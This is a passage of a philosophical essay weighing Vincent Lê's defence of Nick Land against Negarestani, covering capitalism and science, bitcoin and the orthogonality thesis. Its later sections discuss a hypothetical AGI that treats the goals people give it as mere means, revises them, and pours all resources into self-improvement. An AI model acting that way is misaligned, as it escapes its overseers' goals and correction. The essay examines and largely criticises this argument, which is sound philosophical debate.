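Lê accepts Brassier's critique of capitalism but rejects his retreat from politics into science. In reply, Lê draws on Fisher and Negarestani. Fisher thought a break with the manifest image had to be practical as well as intellectual, and looked to art to make people feel it. In his 2011 essay "Drafting the Inhuman", Negarestani agrees with Brassier that Land mistook a human-centred system for the engine of critique. But he objects that Brassier, by turning to the distant death of the sun, leaves capitalism unharmed and trusts that science can flourish alongside it. Negarestani argues that nothing has been more profitable for capitalism than its "clandestine alliance with science".

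Lê uses this to turn Brassier's own charge against him. Brassier relies on science to correct our human-centred picture of the world. If capitalism runs on human wants, and scientists have to work within a system that puts profit first, those wants will constrain science too. Anyone who wants science to correct that picture must therefore oppose capitalism. Lê calls this a "Landian rejoinder", and it resembles Land's own position in 1988.

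Lê is too quick to infer that paying for science distorts it. A commercial motive for asking a question need not make the answer false, although money does influence which questions scientists ask. Drug companies, for example, have more reason to study the diseases of people who can pay. Cosmology, Brassier's main example, also fits Lê's argument poorly, because it earns very little and depends heavily on public money. Abolishing capitalism would not be enough to free science, either. Under Stalin, the Soviet state promoted Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity and persecuted geneticists who opposed it.

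Much therefore depends on what the anti-capitalist politics would be, and Lê leaves this open. He admits that Negarestani does not specify it, and says he lacks the space to do so himself. Land's answer to any such proposal, as an essay in Compact explains, is that capitalism has consumed every attempt to direct the process beyond it, especially those from the left. Without a concrete plan, Lê cannot explain why the next attempt would fare better.

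Lê's footnotes also make Brassier look less indifferent to politics than the main text does. In 2014 Brassier defended "Prometheanism", the view that we should assume no fixed limit to what we can achieve or to how we can transform ourselves and our world. Lê replies that this is still more about understanding ourselves than about changing the world in practice. Even if Lê is right, Brassier had at least begun the political work that Lê accuses him of abandoning.

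### Climate and the direction of history

Other critics doubt that capitalism is heading where Land says. Tuomas thinks an ecological catastrophe is more likely than a singularity, and points out that the same economic growth would cause it. Bitcoin, which Land celebrates as money free of human institutions, consumes a great deal of energy, and Tuomas finds nothing substantial about the climate in Land's work. The objection depends on whether the catastrophe or the singularity comes first, and it now looks weaker because AI has advanced so quickly since 2022, although the climate problem remains.

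Tuomas has a better argument, which doesn't depend on a forecast. If capital is beyond human understanding, Land has no grounds for expecting it to go where he wants, and it may lead nowhere. Compact makes a related complaint, calling accelerationism "far too optimistic" because it gives history a goal that justifies everything on the way. Land could reply that a process can have a direction without having a purpose, as a river does. He explains the direction by positive feedback, in which each improvement in technology makes the next one easier. But systems also contain negative feedback, which dampens change, and Tuomas sees it in the return of hard borders and traditional family values. Land would have to account for this negative feedback and show that positive feedback will outweigh it.

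### Footnote 44

Lê returned to the subject briefly in the 2019 article, which mostly defends Land. The passage concerns Land's view that the market tests what works, whatever we think of the results. Land says that anyone who second-guesses the market faces the "calculation problem", Mises's argument that planners cannot tell which use of resources is best without market prices. In footnote 44, Lê says that "a different transcendental critique of Land's theory of capitalism" is possible, but declines to give it there.

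Lê does not say where to find this critique. The 2017 and 2018 articles contain objections but, by Lê's own account, not a sufficient critique. *Unknown Lands* is a natural place to look, but Hurst dates most of its writing to the same two years, so it probably reflects Lê's thinking before the footnote.

By the time of the interview, Lê thinks capitalism is more secure than Land does. Land now worries that ordinary property exists only by permission of a political authority, and follows Yarvin in asking how capital could defend itself. Lê answers that capitalism "can't be threatened politically", because acting for any goal requires it. He defines capitalism by two features: improving the means of production becomes an end in itself, and competition decides which changes are real improvements.

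If Lê is right, nobody can act to overthrow capitalism, and the political conclusion of 2018 no longer holds. But the definition is so broad that it covers a castaway making a better fishing net without rivals, prices or profits, and Lê finds the same dynamic in ancient Greek contests, experimental science and natural selection. An anti-capitalist could agree that this kind of trial and error is unavoidable and still want to abolish the private ownership of companies.

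## Lê's defence of Land against Reza Negarestani

Lê wrote the 2019 defence of Land in response to Negarestani's *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018), a 579-page book that never names Land. Lê takes Land to be its main target because Negarestani attacks positions of Land's that he used to share. Lê finds ten objections to Land in the book and answers them using Land's *Crypto-Current*, a book on bitcoin and philosophy that Land began serialising on his blog at Halloween 2018.

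In Triple Ampersand's *Skeletal Frameworks Against Abject Rot* (2020), an essay for an online magazine, a supporter of Negarestani declines to read his book in this way, as an implicit point-by-point reply to Land. This seems right for at least some of the ten objections. For example, Negarestani criticises the picture of superintelligence found in the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Lê replies that Land does not share it. But Negarestani may have been criticising only Bostrom and Yudkowsky. Lê's accusation that Negarestani attacks straw men is fair only where Land was the target.

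### Kanzi learns to speak

Negarestani asks what any mind, human or not, must have, and approaches the question by imagining how we might build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to think about anything we can. He begins with an automaton named Kanzi, which has sensors and a few goals, such as self-preservation, but no concepts. It detects something grey and fuzzy emerging from behind a bush and moving towards a black slab. Kanzi can remember this and anticipate what comes next, but it doesn't know that the grey thing is a monkey, or that things may differ from how they seem.

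Negarestani then gives Kanzi a voice and two companions that can already think. They attach sounds to the things it senses, and sometimes they contradict it, so it learns that its own view is only one of several. It also has to learn what each claim implies and rules out. Anyone who calls a thing red, for example, must accept that it is coloured and cannot also call it green. If a companion points out blue mixed in with the red, Kanzi should call the thing purple and draw different conclusions. Negarestani takes this account of meaning from the American philosopher Robert Brandom.

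Negarestani thinks that every mind needs what philosophers call the "space of reasons", the shared practice of giving, asking for and revising reasons in language, while our bodies, senses and history are accidents that a machine need not share. A true AGI would therefore reason with others as we do, however strange it was in other respects. Whatever its ideals, they would be open to "the self-correcting propensities of reason", and Lê reports Negarestani's conclusion that we need not fear a malevolent AGI. This is too hopeful, because a swindler can give reasons fluently and understand other people's perfectly well, and may still not change course.

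### Bitcoin as a rival to reason

Four of the objections concern whether intelligence needs language and society. Negarestani says that it does, and that anyone who attacks reason has to use reason to do so. He adds that theories of superintelligence assume abilities, such as revising one's values, that depend on language. He also argues that a mind could not consist only of induction, or generalising from past experience, because, as Hume showed, past regularities do not guarantee future ones.

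Lê's main counterexample is bitcoin. A digital coin is only information, so its owner could copy it and spend it twice. Banks prevent this by keeping the accounts themselves. Bitcoin replaces the bank with a public ledger, the blockchain, which is copied across many computers. Computers known as miners compete to add each new block of payments and earn new coins. To add a block, they must do calculations that take a lot of computing power but are easy to check. To change an old entry, a cheat would have to redo the calculations faster than the rest of the network adds new ones. Users don't need to persuade or trust each other, and Land says that bitcoin reaches "binding decisions without a referee".

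In *Crypto-Current, An Introduction to Bitcoin and Philosophy*, the version of his opening chapter in the journal *Šum*, Land calls bitcoin an "operational truth procedure" and its ledger "the ultimate criterion of credible existence". Lê explains this in Kant's terms, with the ledger as reality and counterfeit coins as mere appearances. On this reading, philosophers used to separate the two by argument, and now a machine does it without their errors and biases. Reasoning in language would then be one kind of intelligence among several, and perhaps not the best.

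But the ledger settles much less than this. Land himself quotes Bitcoin's inventor, the pseudonymous Satoshi Nakamoto, who promised proof of "the chronological order of transactions", and the developer Jeff Garzik, who says that the network settles on "a timeline of transactions". If a thief steals the secret key to somebody's coins and spends the coins, the ledger records a valid payment. If a customer pays in bitcoin for a bicycle that never arrives, the ledger records only the payment.

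Land comes close to admitting this when he discusses debt. In *Crypto-Current*, he says that a blockchain can preserve the record of a promise, but that "the credit relation has no reality" on it. In the *Šum* version, he says that whatever the blockchain does not in the end include "can only be nothing". Together, these statements imply that a debt such as a mortgage is nothing.

Bitcoin also depends on the kind of discussion it is supposed to replace. Developers write its rules, and miners and users have to agree to run them. For years they argued about how large blocks should be. Larger blocks would hold more payments, but fewer people could afford to keep a full copy of the ledger, which would concentrate control. In 2017 some of those who wanted larger blocks started a rival currency, Bitcoin Cash, with the same ledger up to the day of the split. Each ledger was valid by its own rules,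 so no calculation could show which was the real bitcoin. Land recognises this difficulty when he writes that if the network stays decentralised only because it has supporters, and not merely players, it has not yet become autonomous.

Bitcoin lets strangers agree on a record without discussing each entry. That is a real achievement, but it is little evidence about minds. A coin-sorting machine also separates genuine coins from fakes without discussion, and people don't consider it a rival to human thought.

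Lê has a better example in connectionism, the theory that complex behaviour can arise from many simple linked units without anyone writing rules for it. Today's language models are networks of this kind, and they are far more capable than a ledger. But because they were trained on human writing, they do not show that intelligence is possible without language either.

Lê's other replies are brief. He argues that Land does not contradict himself, because Land accepts that reason works and denies only that it is the sole or best form of intelligence. On induction, he says that if thinking combines several methods, there may be combinations other than ours. He could have replied more strongly that Hume's problem is just as hard for a community that talks as for a machine that doesn't. *Stupidity & Geist* (Triple Ampersand, 2019), a largely sympathetic review, adds that experiments support a rival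 theory, in which perception works by predicting what comes next and correcting the errors.

"A Darkness unto Itself", a reply apparently by Negarestani and published in 2026, still maintains that rational agency requires a place in the space of reasons. But it no longer treats Kanzi's development as the likely path of contemporary AI, whose powers of action can grow without this kind of rationality. This concession helps Lê and removes much of the reassurance that Negarestani offered in 2018. If machines can become very capable without joining the space of reasons, we cannot count on them to revise their goals when we give them good reasons to.

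### Fixed human nature

Negarestani (2014), in *The Labor of the Inhuman, Part I*, describes the human as a "constructible hypothesis", meaning that we find out what we are by revising it. He thinks antihumanists miss this because they want to destroy human nature but still assume, like the old humanists who revered it, that it is fixed. In *Intelligence and Spirit* he similarly criticises people who treat capitalism as the final form of society and those who picture time as a flood that will sweep humanity away.

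Lê replies that Land's argument does not depend on a fixed human nature. Land can accept that people change and still expect something else to surpass them, just as one can expect chess players to keep improving without ever catching up with computers. Land even criticises Kant for taking our basic concepts as given instead of explaining where they come from. Lê's reply is a good answer to the charge that antihumanism is inconsistent.

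Lê then says that the real dogmatist is Negarestani, because he mistakes one local kind of intelligence for the only kind. This assumes what Lê has to prove. Negarestani argued that any mind, human or not, needs language and other minds. If his argument works, this requirement is not specific to one local kind of intelligence.

Lê's reply about capitalism is weaker. He says that capitalism cannot be the finished form of history because it constantly replaces its own firms and methods. But Negarestani's point was that people could agree to run society by different rules. Constant change within a system does not mean that people cannot replace it.

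Lê also reports Negarestani's political objection that antihumanists often end up supporting reactionary regimes that preserve the worst of the humanity they wanted to abolish. Lê never answers it in the article. *Skeletal Frameworks* develops the objection, arguing that Land wanted to dissolve the human subject but had no plan for what to build afterwards, and that neoreaction, with its company-run state, filled the gap. Deleuze and Guattari would call this reterritorialisation. At a conference in 1994, the philosopher Manuel DeLanda had warned Land that if we dismantle the old structures too quickly, they may fall on us "harder than ever".

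This plausibly describes Land's career, but it does not show that antihumanism had to lead there. Mark Fisher came out of the same group at Warwick and moved to the left. Lê's silence is still a weakness, because neoreaction is Negarestani's best evidence for the objection.

### Intelligence as the goal of every goal

Negarestani's three remaining objections are about whether a mind can choose its own ends. He distinguishes reasons from causes, and argues that nature causes us to think but does not determine what we should aim at. In his view, a self-organising system such as a market is therefore not truly intelligent unless it can set its own norms. He also argues that the eventual death of everything does not determine what we should care about.

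Lê answers with Land's four-step argument against the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky defend. The thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine might have no goal except making paperclips.

1. Anyone who pursues a goal unintelligently will probably fail, so to pursue any goal is also to pursue intelligence as a means.
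2. Goals differ from one agent to another, but they all require this means.
3. Intelligence is therefore what every agent really wants, and its particular goal is only a way of acquiring more.
4. An AGI that understood itself would see this. It would treat any goal we gave it as a means to improving itself, and would put all its resources into improvement.

Land summarises the central idea as "means are the end". Bostrom could accept the first two steps with little change, since he too expects most intelligent agents to seek greater intelligence as a means, but he and Land disagree from the third step on.

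In Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025), a talk that answers Lê by name, Negarestani attacks Land's argument that if everything we want leads through "Pythia", Land's name for a superintelligence, then what we really want is Pythia. Negarestani replies that he needs oxygen to write, but it does not follow that he really wants oxygen rather than writing.

Oxygen is perhaps too easy a case, because a writer soon has enough of it, while more intelligence might always be useful. In an invented example that allows for this, an agent wants to make as many units of something as it can in ten years, and starts with the ability to make one a year. Each year it can either produce units or spend the whole year doubling its output rate. After *k* years of improvement, it makes 2^*k* units a year for the remaining 10 − *k* years, for a total of 2^*k* × (10 − *k*).

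| Years spent improving | Units per year afterwards | Years left to produce | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 32 | 5 | 160 |
| 8 | 256 | 2 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 | 1 | 512 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0 | 0 |

The agent does best if it spends eight or nine of its ten years on improvement and then stops. If ability were its real goal, it would improve for all ten years and produce nothing. So an agent can spend nearly all its time on a means without that means becoming its end.

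Without a deadline the result is more favourable to Land. If the agent spends one more year improving, it loses a year's output but permanently doubles its rate of production, so it draws level after two years and then stays ahead. The same will be true every later year. An agent that always followed this reasoning would never produce anything, and an observer could not distinguish it from one that wanted intelligence for its own sake. Yet never producing is the worst plan by the agent's own standard. It has a reason to stop improving at some point, even though no point is best, and it has that reason only because it still wants the units. Most real agents also run some risk of destruction, and improvement usually gets harder, so eventually further delay no longer increases the output they can expect.

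Another problem with the fourth step is that an agent that wants units would reject a proposal to give up that goal, because doing so would result in fewer units. Lê calls it "the height of anthropocentric hubris" to think that a superintelligence could remain enslaved to our goals while we choose our own. But the orthogonality thesis does not require the superintelligence to be enslaved. A machine built to want paperclips would want them as sincerely as parents want their children to thrive, and it need not have any truer wish that this goal suppresses.

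Lê also appeals to competition, since an agent that neglects its own intelligence will probably lose to one that does not. Negarestani objects that winning is not a justification. He is right, but Land may only be making a forecast, and a forecast can be correct without justifying anything. However, an agent with some other goal can work just as hard to improve itself, which is a problem for the forecast. In the example, such an agent spends the first eight years exactly as an agent that cared only about intelligence would. Competition may reward improvement, but so far it gives neither agent a reason to abandon its goal. People whose interests conflicted with either machine's might not notice the difference for a long time, because both machines would want the same resources.

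Lê groups Negarestani with Bostrom and Yudkowsky because all three separate goals from intelligence. But Negarestani, like Land, expects a true AGI to be able to revise the goals we give it. He thinks it would do so through argument with others rather than through an inbuilt drive. He also thinks that intelligence ought to improve itself. He and Land therefore agree more than Lê's article suggests. They differ here over whether self-improvement is a norm that we can discuss or a drive that nobody can refuse.

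The argument does little to answer the objection about extinction. Even if every mind must seek intelligence, that does not show whether the death of the universe should matter to it. Lê defends Land's nihilism here without appealing to death, which Lê elsewhere treats as the centre of Land's method.

### "Only time will tell"

Lê ends the article by saying that neither humanists nor antihumanists can settle the matter, and that "only time will tell". Negarestani singles out this line in his 2025 talk, arguing that to say time will decide is "to offer a reason while pretending reasons are ...". He accuses Lê and Land of replacing standards with a mechanism and then dismissing every objection as interference. He argues that a price, for example, records what happened under a certain distribution of power and scarcity, but does not show whether the result was right. Negarestani warns that he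 will not be polite, and much of the talk concerns Land's style and following more than his arguments. It never discusses bitcoin, Lê's main example.

Lê could reply that once we have good reasons to trust a procedure, we can let it run without further discussion, as we do with a calculator. But we need reasons again when the procedure fails, or when people disagree about what it should do, as bitcoin's users did over the size of its blocks.

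Over time, we can learn only which kind of intelligence lasts. Land's argument requires the survivor to be closer to reality than we are, and lasting longer is not evidence of that. Bacteria outlived the dinosaurs and may well outlive us, but they don't understand the world better than either.
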